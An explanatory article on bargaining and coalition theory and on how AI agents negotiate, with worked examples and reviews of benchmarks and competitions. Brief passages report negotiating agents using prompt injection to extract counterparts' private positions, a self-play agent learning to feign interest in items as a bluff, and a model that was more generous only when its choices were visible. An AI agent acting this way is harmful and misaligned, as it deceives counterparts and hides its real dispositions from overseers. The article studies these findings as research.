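# AI agents in negotiation and coalition building, and what their skill could mean for political institutions

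## What are bargaining and coalition formation?

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different terms either settle on terms or walk away, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. In coalition formation, some members of a larger group join forces to get what none of them could get alone. The two often occur together, because the members of a coalition have to agree on how to share what they win. After an election that leaves no party with a majority, for example, party leaders do both at once.

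AI agents have begun to do some of this work, so far mostly in experiments, games and small markets. An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps toward a goal. Today it is usually a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, equipped with instructions and tools. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a tenant sends an agent to negotiate with a landlord, the tenant is the principal, and she will pay the rent that the agent agrees to. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules by which people make binding collective decisions, such as a parliament, an agency or a treaty body. Members of institutions reach many of their decisions by bargaining, so AI agents' skill at bargaining could matter outside markets. The theory is much older than AI agents, and its basic terms apply to any party that has preferences and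 can accept or refuse an offer.

### A sale with one price

A seller will accept no less than 40 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than 70. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Any price from 40 to 70 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, so this is the range of possible deals. Its width, 30, is the surplus, the total gain that the sale creates. A price of 45 gives 5 of that surplus to the seller and 25 to the buyer, and a price of 65 does the reverse. If the seller instead wanted at least 70 and the buyer would pay no more than 40, there would be no range of possible deals, and both would be right to walk away.

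The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. The disagreement point determines each party's reservation value, since a party should refuse any terms that are worse for it than no deal. If a second buyer made a firm offer of 50, the seller's reservation value would rise to 50 and the surplus available with the first buyer would shrink to 20. Much of what people call bargaining power comes from alternatives like this.

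None of this settles which price between 40 and 70 the two should expect. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, approached the question by listing conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long menu, they would still choose it from a shorter menu that contains it.
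- The units in which each party's satisfaction is expressed make no difference.

He then proved that only one rule meets them all. Under this rule, called the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their two gains, each measured from the disagreement point.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and the first deal otherwise, would have a product above 1, which is the largest possible. The available deals therefore all lie in a larger, symmetrical set in which no pair of gains adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions select the point where each party gains 1. That point is also available in the original set, so by the third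 condition the parties choose it there too.

In the bicycle sale, the product of the two sides' gains is (p − 40) × (70 − p), where p is the price. It is highest at a price of 55, where it equals 225, compared with 200 at a price of 50 or 60. At 55, each side gains 15. Nash showed that the two sides always gain equally when money is a fair measure of what both gain. If the seller has the rival offer of 50, the same calculation gives a price of 60.

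The figure of 55 depends on strong idealisations that Nash stated openly: both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and are equally skilled at bargaining. Real negotiators usually keep their limits private. If the seller convinces the buyer that she cannot go below 60, the range appears to be 60 to 70, and an even split gives a price of 65. If the buyer also pretends that he cannot go above 50, the two false limits do not overlap, and they may lose a sale worth 30 to them together. The Nash solution is therefore most useful as a benchmark. A price well away from 55 suggests that one of the idealisations has failed, possibly that of equal skill.

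Nash's first paper also assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. A party that can make failure to agree worse for the other side can shift both the disagreement point and the resulting deal in its own favour.

The account so far leaves out the haggling itself, but a model that includes it gives nearly the same result. In this model, two equally patient parties take turns making offers, and the surplus keeps only a fraction d of its value from each round to the next. The party that makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, that party gets about 15.8 of the 30 and the other gets about 14.2. The split approaches 15 each as the loss from delay shrinks.

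Bargaining differs from persuasion, which changes what somebody believes. If the seller shows the buyer that the bicycle has new brakes, and he would now pay up to 80, she has persuaded him. They still have to bargain over a price between her minimum of 40 and his new maximum of 80, and he can agree to 60 without changing his mind about anything else. Evidence that a system persuades well is therefore only indirect evidence that it bargains well. Bargaining also differs from coordination, which involves no conflict of interest. Once the two have agreed on a price, and both are equally free at ten and at eleven on Saturday, they only need to choose the same hour to meet.

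### Trades across several issues

When two parties negotiate only over a price, whatever one gains the other loses. Most negotiations cover more than one issue, and the parties seldom give the issues the same relative importance. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have to settle the rent and the move-in date. The tenant assigns 80 points to getting her way entirely on the rent and 20 to getting it on the date, while the landlord assigns 30 points to the rent and 70 to the date.

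| Deal | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 40 + 10 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| A gets her rent, B gets his date | 80 | 70 | 150 |

The even split looks fair but wastes a third of the available value. Both parties do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it.

Distributive bargaining is bargaining over a fixed amount, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining covers several issues that the parties value differently, so trades can benefit both. Walsh, in the MIT business school article *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, credits Richard Walton and Robert McKersie with making the distinction famous in their 1965 book *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, though people had understood it intuitively before. Jared Curhan, who studies the psychology of negotiation,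 told Walsh that many negotiators wrongly treat every gain for one side as an equal loss for the other. Walton and McKersie also drew attention to the bargaining within each side. McKersie had learned from a United Automobile Workers official how the union decided when to push and when to concede. An organisation that uses an agent has to settle such questions among its own members before the agent can act for it.

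Nash's 1950 example of bargaining was an integrative trade. Two people, Bill and Jack, own nine small objects between them and have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Using the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. Jack receives the ball even though Bill values it more, because without money Bill can compensate him only in goods. If the points were dollars and the two could also pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9. Legislators make comparable trades when one votes for another's bill in return for support on his own.

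A and B can still disagree over shares after a good trade. B might ask for some of the rent back, which would move them from 80 and 70 to another deal that wastes nothing. The Nash solution leaves them at 80 and 70, where the product of their gains is highest. But Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could have hoped for. A and B could each have hoped for 100 points, so A gives back one eleventh of the rent issue, which leaves both with about 72.7. Each solution follows mathematically from its axioms, but the parties still have to choose which idea of a fair deal to use.

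### Three parties and a majority vote

A third party changes the problem because two of the three can now make a deal without the other. If A, B and C divide 100 by majority vote, any two of them can pass any division they like.

The standard description of such a situation is its characteristic function, which gives the amount each possible coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do (Shapley 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*). Here a single party can be sure of 0, and any pair or all three together can be sure of 100. The function leaves out who speaks first and who trusts whom. In this simple form, it also assumes that members can transfer winnings freely among themselves, as they can with money.

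The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. According to Serrano's encyclopedia article *Cooperative Games* (2007), the economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies defined it for game theory in the 1950s. Aumann described it in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961) as the set of outcomes from which there is no tendency to move away.

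In the three-party game, the core is empty. For a division to be safe, A and B together must receive at least 100, since they could take that much on their own. The same is true of B and C, and of A and C. Adding the three minimums gives 300 but counts each party twice, so a safe division would need at least 150, and there is only 100 to divide.

Any deal can therefore be outbid. Suppose A and B agree on 50 each. C, who gets nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40, which both prefer. A then offers C 50 and keeps 50. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer A 55. An equal three-way split can also be outbid, since any two members can drop the third and take 50 each. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, but real committees do pass budgets. Something outside the characteristic function must keep those deals stable, such as a deadline, a rule about who may propose, or the damage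 from a reputation for breaking one's word. Experiments are needed to test whether groups of AI agents find anything similar.

Other games have a core. In Shapley's example, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove, the only division in the core gives the left-glove owner the whole dollar, because the other two will undercut each other down to nothing. Owners of the more plentiful gloves can gain by acting together, even when this reduces the total value. With three right gloves and two left ones, two of the right-glove owners might withdraw from the market to make right gloves scarce. This would cut the number of pairs sold from two to one, but Shapley thought the threat was credible enough that it might well raise the price of right gloves. He noted that the tactic is common where collusion is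 possible.

The Shapley value instead measures how much each party contributes. If the parties join a group one at a time, each can be credited with the amount it adds to what the group can win. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. In the majority game, the first party to join adds nothing, the second adds 100 by giving the group a majority, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 33⅓. Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that distributes the whole amount, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives nothing to a party that never contributes, and, when two games are combined, gives each party the sum of its values in the two games.

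A division according to the Shapley value need not be stable, as the equal split among A, B and C has already shown. In the glove market, it gives the left-glove owner two thirds of a dollar and each of the others a sixth, which lies outside the core. The division is stable in convex games, where a newcomer adds more the larger the coalition it joins. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the value of such a game lies at the centre of the core.

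Political scientists use the Shapley value to measure power because it can differ sharply from a count of seats. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. Two large parties hold 46 seats each, a third party holds 5, and three small parties hold one each. Either large party can form a majority with the other or with the party of 5, and no majority needs the small parties. This is the same game as that of A, B and C. The party of 5 has a value of one third, the same as each large party, and the small parties have a value of zero. These values depend only on the seats and the voting rule, but how much the party of 5 actually gets also depends on how well its leaders bargain.

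## What skills do bargaining and coalition building demand of an AI agent?

Bargaining well takes several separate skills, and an agent can be good at some and poor at others. Suppose that a small town wants to build a water plant with four of its seven neighbouring councils. The plant costs 60 million and can serve five members. If the plan fails, the town will have to repair its old works for 16 million, which is therefore its reservation value. Each neighbour has one too, which it keeps to itself:

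| Council | Ashby | Brook | Carr | Dale | Elm | Ford | Glen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay (millions) | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The four partners have to contribute at least 44 million together. Ashby, Brook, Carr and Dale would together pay up to 50 million, which leaves a surplus of 6 million for the five members to divide. The town's AI agent has to find this deal, or another workable one, without seeing the table.

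In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) grouped the capabilities needed for cooperation into four categories. Understanding means predicting what others will do and what will follow from one's own actions. Communication means exchanging information, including between parties who have reasons to deceive each other. Commitment means making promises and threats believable. Institutions are the rules and norms that shape everybody's choices. These categories apply to all kinds of cooperation, from driving in traffic to preparing for pandemics, so describing the skills of an agent that bargains and builds coalitions requires finer ones.

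### Understanding what people want

An agent must first know its principal's preferences well enough to rank possible deals as the principal would. Suppose a town tells its agent to keep costs low but doesn't mention that the councillors would pay 2 million extra to keep a veto over water charges. If the agent gives up the veto to save 1 million, it follows its instructions but gets a deal the councillors think is worse than keeping the veto. A researcher can test this skill by showing the agent and the councillors the same pairs of deals and counting how often they choose the same one.

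Better instructions solve only part of the problem. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people may be unable to state their preferences completely and may not be fully aware of them. The councillors may also disagree with one another. Dafoe and colleagues leave most of this problem to alignment research, which tries to make a machine's goals match those its principal intends. Their scheme takes each party's preferences as given, but someone who sends an agent into a negotiation cannot do that.

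The agent also has to infer what the other councils want and what they will accept. A deal can fail because one side does not know what the other wants, even when their interests do not conflict. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a researcher wants to work with a colleague on one particular problem, and the colleague would be happy with either of two, as long as they work together. If the colleague does not know the researcher's preference, she may pick the wrong problem, and both lose.

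Conflicting interests make inference harder. Ashby would pay 14 million but has reason to claim that it can afford only 9. If the agent believes this claim, it may drop its best partner. Costly actions are better evidence than claims. A council that has paid for a pipeline survey has shown more interest than one that has sent a friendly letter. The agent must also consider what the others know about its own position. Ashby can hold out for better terms if it learns that Brook has withdrawn. Researchers can test this skill by asking the agent, before each offer, to estimate the other side's limit and the chance of acceptance. In a designed exercise, they know the true limits and can score the estimates.

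An agent can know what everyone wants and still miss the best deal, so valuing packages and finding trades is a separate skill. Suppose Brook would pay 3 million more to have the plant and its jobs on its own land, while the town would give up its preferred site for 1 million. Moving the plant to Brook raises the surplus from 6 million to 8 million. An agent that settles the cost shares first and then treats the site as a separate dispute may never find this trade. The natural test is to compare the total value of the final deal with the highest total available.

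### Messages and promises

To communicate information as intended, an agent needs what Dafoe and colleagues call common ground, the background knowledge that both sides take for granted. If the agent offers Dale "a fifth of the costs", meaning construction costs, and Dale's officials accept because they assume running costs are included, the two sides have agreed to different deals. Asking the officials to restate the terms would expose the mistake. Testing persuasion requires comparing the recipient's views before and after the exchange. The agent must also know what to keep back. If it reveals the town's limit of 16 million when Ashby asks, the town will probably end up paying close to that.

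Even a clear message may not be believable. When the town and Dale want to meet on the same day, neither gains by lying about the date. But when the agent claims that the town cannot pay more than 11 million, Dale has good reason to doubt it.

Some of these skills can be seen in transcripts. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and used another model to label their messages. The labels recorded, among other things, whether the other side accepted a proposal, whether the proposal benefited both sides or only one, whether the sender considered the other side's perspective, and whether an offer was conditional. A high acceptance rate doesn't show skill by itself, because an agent can raise it by giving too much away.

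Commitment matters when understanding and communication are not enough. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, and both know it, so talking changes nothing. The problem disappears if one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

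The councils face a similar problem if each wants the plant but would rather let the others pay for the design work. Dafoe and colleagues describe a device that might help, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. Participating states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have made the same promise. The town's agent could likewise draft a pledge that takes effect only when four councils have signed it, so none risks paying alone. Other ways to make promises believable include a reputation worth protecting, a trusted third party with the power to decide, and software that carries out an agreement automatically.

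An agent has to make commitments it can keep and judge whether others will keep theirs. It fails at the first if it promises the plant site to both Brook and Carr, and at the second if it counts on Dale's money before Dale's councillors have voted on their budget. Researchers can compare the agent's promises with its later actions, and its forecasts of who will pay with who actually pays.

### Choosing partners and keeping track

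An agent can choose four partners from seven councils in 35 ways. To choose well, it must compare each partner with the best available replacement. Elm would pay up to 10 million, so Ashby is worth keeping only if it pays more than that. If Ashby refuses, the agent should eventually drop it. But if the agent does so too early, Ashby may persuade Brook to leave as well. The best four remaining councils could then pay only 42 million, and the plan would fail because it was 2 million short. In an exercise with known limits, researchers can check whether the agent found the best available coalition and whether it secured a replacement before breaking with a partner.

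The eight parties form 28 pairs, and a change in one relationship can affect the others. The agent has to remember who has offered what, which promises are still open and what it learned in confidence. It fails if it tells Carr the limit that Brook revealed privately, or relies on an offer from Dale that has expired. A researcher can interrupt the talks, ask the agent for a full account and count the errors. Yao and colleagues observed that extensive social interaction could make reasoning less coherent in o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that was otherwise strong at planning. Newer models may cope better, but the finding is a reason to test memory separately from planning.

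Institutions, the fourth of Dafoe and colleagues' headings, become important once a coalition has to last. When promises alone are too weak, a skilled agent would propose rules to support them. For example, the councils could pay deposits into a joint account, set a deadline for signing or create a water board that fines late payers. If the agent leaves out a rule for how members leave, the coalition may collapse at the first budget crisis.

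A 2024 contest was an attempt to measure several of these skills separately. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams built agents by writing code around the same small language model, Gemma 2, and the agents then faced situations they had not seen before. In one, the leaders of two villages had to negotiate an alliance against raiders while also satisfying their own people. In another, workers could win higher wages only if enough of them went on strike, although each could earn more that day by working.

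Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these skills a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, respect for conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion mainly distinguished the best agents from a simple baseline agent. These results support testing skills one at a time. The scores come from a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, and Smith and colleagues note that some teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

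### Four ways to score a negotiator

Negotiation researchers often judge skill by how much value a negotiator claims for itself, how much value the deal creates for everyone, how satisfied the counterpart is and how often the negotiator reaches agreement. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) scored a large competition between AI agents on the first three measures and on the number of turns taken to reach a deal. They analysed the rate of agreement separately.

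An agent's results show how well it did, but not why. If the town gets no plant, the rate of agreement falls whether the agent misjudged Ashby, worded an offer badly or trusted an empty promise. Dafoe and colleagues' headings help identify the cause. They are less useful for scoring agents, because one that understands everyone perfectly may use that knowledge to take the whole surplus.

The four measures can also conflict. Suppose the agent proposes that the town pay 14 million, which is a gain of 2 million over repairing the old works. With a 90% chance of success, its expected gain is 1.8 million. Proposing to pay only 11 million raises the gain to 5 million but leaves the partners only 1 million of surplus to share. If the chance of success then falls to 30%, the expected gain is 1.5 million. A researcher who counts only completed deals would rate the tougher agent higher, even though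 its average gain is lower once failures are included. In the competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents reached more deals but claimed less in each one.

Creating value can conflict with claiming it, because finding trades requires sharing information that the other side can exploit. If the agent admits how little the town cares about the site, Brook may offer less for it. A high rate of agreement can also include bad deals, such as one where the agent agrees to pay 17 million and leaves the town worse off. A counterpart may be satisfied only because it never learned what it gave away.

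A high score for one agent can also be bad for the group. Some of the agent's gains may come out of its partners' shares, and the deal may also harm people outside it. Suppose the new plant uses up the last rights to take water from the river, and each of the three excluded councils has to spend 3 million more on another source. The five members together gain 6 million, but the outsiders lose 9 million. The agent can still score very well on all four measures, because none of them includes the outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual who wants to do well from that of a planner who wants a whole population to do well. In this example, an individual member can do well from a deal that the planner would reject, because members and outsiders together lose 3 million.

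Dafoe and colleagues also warn that many cooperative skills help with coercion. An agent that knows which council is desperate for water can design a helpful trade or an effective threat. They still expect large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to be good for society overall. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperation add up. They call this a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the skills being widely shared.

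### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the willingness. The town's agent might see a fair deal with Elm but keep pressing for the last million, and more skill would not change that. Or it might offer everyone fair terms but word them so badly that Brook leaves, which greater willingness would not prevent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to. They add that agents who serve their principals faithfully can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

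An agent can be too cooperative. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) treats cooperativeness as a scale with a bias at each end. At one end, an agent refuses to share or coordinate even when its objective calls for it. At the other, it sacrifices its objective to accommodate others. Such an agent might pay the full 16 million when the partners would have accepted 12 million.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing one condition at a time. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed language models in a simulation where the models earned credits to pay for their own running costs. The models chose between options that gave different amounts to themselves and to another model. In one setting, the other model would never learn of the choice, while in another, future partners would see a record of it. If a model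 is more generous when future partners will see its choice, at least part of its generosity is probably a means to an end.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits when its choices were public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other models' credits as highly as its own whether or not its choices were public. Observers who saw only the public choices could easily have mistaken the two for equally cooperative. Perrault and Wilder caution that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour. The credits were also fictional, so the results do not show how either model would treat seven councils and a real budget.

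### What machines have and what they lack

The town's agent could talk to all seven councils at once and revise every offer as soon as one of them replied. Vaccaro and colleagues recount that in 2022 Walmart adopted a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that staff could not feasibly handle one by one. This example shows that companies use AI for large numbers of negotiations, but not that running several linked talks in parallel produces better coalitions. The councils' own procedures would also limit the gain, since an agent that sends an offer in seconds may still have to wait a month for the next council meeting.

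Judging from how software works, a very low cost per message would let an agent explore far more packages than a human team could, but the people who receive the messages still need time to read them. Software also does not get bored or sleepy, so it can keep going after human negotiators would settle just to go home. Its accuracy may still decline as a negotiation grows longer and more complicated, and that has to be measured for each system.

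Copying is a more unusual advantage. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate an AI system and spread its training cost over millions of copies. One good negotiator could therefore work for thousands of towns. Copies might also cooperate with little communication because each can predict the others, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Perrault and Wilder told models that their success would depend on average results over many rounds, Claude Fable 5.1 favoured copies of itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became more selfish.

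However, an AI agent has no legal standing of its own. It cannot own property or owe a debt, so its promise to Brook is worth only as much as the authority the town has given it. It also lacks the personal reputation that a long-serving town clerk has. The town can replace the agent tomorrow or run it under another name, and its counterparts may not know whether they are dealing with the same system. Reputation can instead attach to the town or to the company that built the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's response to publicity suggests that a visible record can influence some models, at least in a simulation.

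The agent also has no ordinary stake in the result. It will not drink the water or pay the charges, and Perrault and Wilder point out that it is unclear what current models want at all. Lacking a stake might help the agent ignore an insult that would make a mayor walk out, but it might also make the agent's assurances less convincing than those of a mayor who has to live with the deal and face the voters. Both effects are conjectures, and they could depend on whether the other councils send people or agents to negotiate.

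## How do AI agents bargain with one other party, and how well?

Programmers built bargaining agents long before today's language models. The early agents exchanged numerical offers, and each needed little more than a rule for how fast to concede. Later ones learned from practice, and most current ones follow instructions written in ordinary language.

### Conceding along a curve

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described a family of such rules. The agent starts with an opening offer, a reservation value and a deadline. In simplified form, its offer in round t is:

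opening offer + (reservation value − opening offer) × (t / T)^(1/b)

Here T is the final round and b sets the pace of concession. The agent makes its opening offer in round 0 and offers its reservation value in round T. If b is 1, it concedes in equal steps. A smaller b makes it concede later, and a larger b makes it concede earlier.

In the earlier bicycle sale, the seller would accept as little as 40 and the buyer would pay up to 70. The seller's agent opens at 90, the buyer's agent opens at 20, and they have ten rounds to bargain.

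| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, b = 0.5 | 90 | 88 | 82 | 72 | 58 | 40 |
| Seller, b = 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Seller, b = 2 | 90 | 68 | 58 | 51 | 45 | 40 |
| Buyer, b = 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The two make a deal roughly where their curves cross. Against this buyer, the stubborn seller gets about 59, the steady one 55 and the eager one about 51. Holding out gets the seller a higher price but risks losing the sale. If the buyer's agent were equally stubborn, the two would meet at 55 only after round 8. If either side had to leave at round 8, the seller would still be asking for 58 and the buyer offering 52, so there would be no sale.

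A fixed curve is also predictable, so a buyer who works out the formula and the deadline can wait until round 10 and pay 40. Faratin and colleagues therefore described rules that respond to the other side, for example by matching its concessions. When there are several issues to negotiate, a designer can apply the curve to the total points of a package. The agent can then choose, from packages worth the same to its principal, the one the other side will probably like best.

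Teams still write negotiating programs and enter them in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. ANAC (2026) bases one league's standings on 25,600 negotiations over eight scenarios. An agent that follows a simple concession curve cannot offer terms worse than its reservation value, because the formula stops there, but agents that work in language have no such guarantee.

### Learning from practice

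In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to bargain in English. They first collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, which added up to 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate these conversations by predicting the next word, given one side's point values. The network sounded like a negotiator, but it gave in too easily.

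The researchers then trained the network through self-play, in which one copy bargained with another and its final score served as a reward. Training made word choices that had led to high scores more likely. Only one copy learned while the other stayed fixed, because the conversations drifted away from human English when both learned. The researchers also added planning. Before sending a message, the agent simulated how the rest of the conversation might go after each of several candidate messages, and chose the one with the best average score.

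The agent that combined self-play with planning bargained harder. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. But it reached a deal in only 57% of these talks, compared with 77% for the network that imitated people. With failed talks counted as zero, the agent averaged 4.6 points and the imitating network 4.7, so bargaining harder did not raise the average score against people.

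Self-play also produced a tactic that nobody had programmed. The agent sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it, and later gave the item up as though making a sacrifice. It learned to do this because its reward counted only the points from the current deal. Points won by bluffing counted as much as points won honestly, and no partner ever came back to punish a bluff.

### Steering a model with written instructions

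A general-purpose language model can bargain without special training. Its user writes a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a buyer's agent a description of the product, its retail price and a budget. They told it to get the lowest possible price, to reject any deal over the budget, and to reveal the budget only if necessary. At each turn, the model read these instructions and the conversation so far and wrote the next message. A second model then extracted the latest price and judged whether the buyer's agent had accepted the deal, rejected it or was still negotiating.

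An agent built on a language model can explain an offer, ask a question or respond to an issue its designer never thought of. But it is less reliable at staying within its limits. It usually follows a budget stated in its prompt, whereas an agent that uses a concession formula cannot make an offer beyond its reservation value.

### The MIT competition

The best-known test of bargaining prompts is the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT. Walsh dates it to February 2025 in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Every entrant's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in results came mainly from the instructions. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and in a preliminary round their agents negotiated the sale of a table. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

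An earlier count of the contest gives about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in the journal PNAS, gives more than 180,000 because it includes the preliminary round. The final round had 197 agents, which makes 115,836 negotiations if each agent met every other once in each role in all three scenarios. The same calculation for the 254 agents that sold and bought the table in the preliminary round gives 64,262. The total is 180,098, exactly the number of transcripts that Vaccaro and colleagues list. Over both rounds, 278 people took part, and all the negotiations were between agents.

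Agents scored little or nothing if they failed to reach a deal. In the chair sale, an agent scored the difference between its price and its alternative, such as what a used-furniture store would pay, or zero without a deal. In the two contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points with a deal and got 500 without one. An agent that demands more can therefore end up with a lower average once failed negotiations are included, as in the town's talks over the water plant.

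Among completed deals, warm agents, which are friendly and sympathetic, claimed less, while dominant agents, which press their own case, claimed more. Across all negotiations, however, warmth was associated with better results on every main measure, because warm agents reached deals more often. Gratitude, a positive tone and questions were also associated with reaching a deal, while long conversations tended to end without one.

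An agent can build rapport and still bargain hard. MIT Sloan describes an entrant called "Therapist 2.0", whose creator told it to build rapport above all else, then use everything it had learned from listening to get the most out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to be ruthless and care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value.

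These associations do not show that adding friendly phrases to a prompt would raise its score, because the entrants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so agents could not later repay goodwill or take revenge. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. Hard bargaining had a small advantage when Anthropic's employees used agents to trade books, according to the newspaper Prothom Alo.

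"NegoMate", the overall winner, owed much of its success to preparation. Its prompt told the model to reason step by step before bargaining, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The agent had to work out:

- its role and the order of its goals;
- how much each issue mattered to those goals;
- an acceptable price range and the point at which to walk away;
- what the other side probably wanted and what it might know;
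- which of several strategies suited the case.

The prompt also told the agent to hide this reasoning from its counterpart. Using this method, the agent ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and its counterparts' satisfaction was the second highest in the contest. The steps would be familiar to any teacher of negotiation. People tend to skip them when short of time, but the agent went through them before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

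Some entries instead used prompt injection, which manipulates the other model's instructions. One of them got its counterparts to reveal their private positions and became one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. Prompt injection works because language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in a conversation, so the agent's high score for claiming value partly reflected a weakness in its counterparts.

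These results are now out of date as a measure of what models can do. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its low price. At the message lengths and rates they list, a thousand chair negotiations cost about 90 cents. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, which probably shrinks the advantage of a prompt like NegoMate's. The lesson about scoring should last longer, because it depends on how much is lost when a negotiation fails and applies to any model.

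### Newer models against people and one another

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models directly in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, using a platform they built called NegotiationArena. The models traded resources, split a sum of money over several turns, and bargained as buyer and seller. An agent that pretended to be desperate could raise its payoff by about 20% against GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same three games.

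In a more demanding test, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had models negotiate with MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course, using exercises adapted from such courses. In the first exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Neither side knew the other's limit, and they had up to six rounds of messages to agree on a price. Over the 68 talks in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In the bicycle sale, where the surplus was 30, that share would give the agent about 18 and the person about 12.

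The advantage was statistically significant whether or not the model had extra planning software. But the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of the gap could have come from the roles. The second exercise, a job offer with several issues, assigned roles at random. The students had also just been coached in how to find trades. They took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison included only 40 negotiations, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side.

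Zhu, Cui and colleagues used another job negotiation to measure how much value two people, or two copies of one model, could create together. The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the highest possible total on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0%, while pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents, from Anthropic, reached 80.0%. The researchers then added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set a goal for each round. With this software, the Claude pairs rose to 90.3% and the GPT-5 pairs barely changed, at 97.0%. A model's score in this kind of test therefore depends partly on the software around it.

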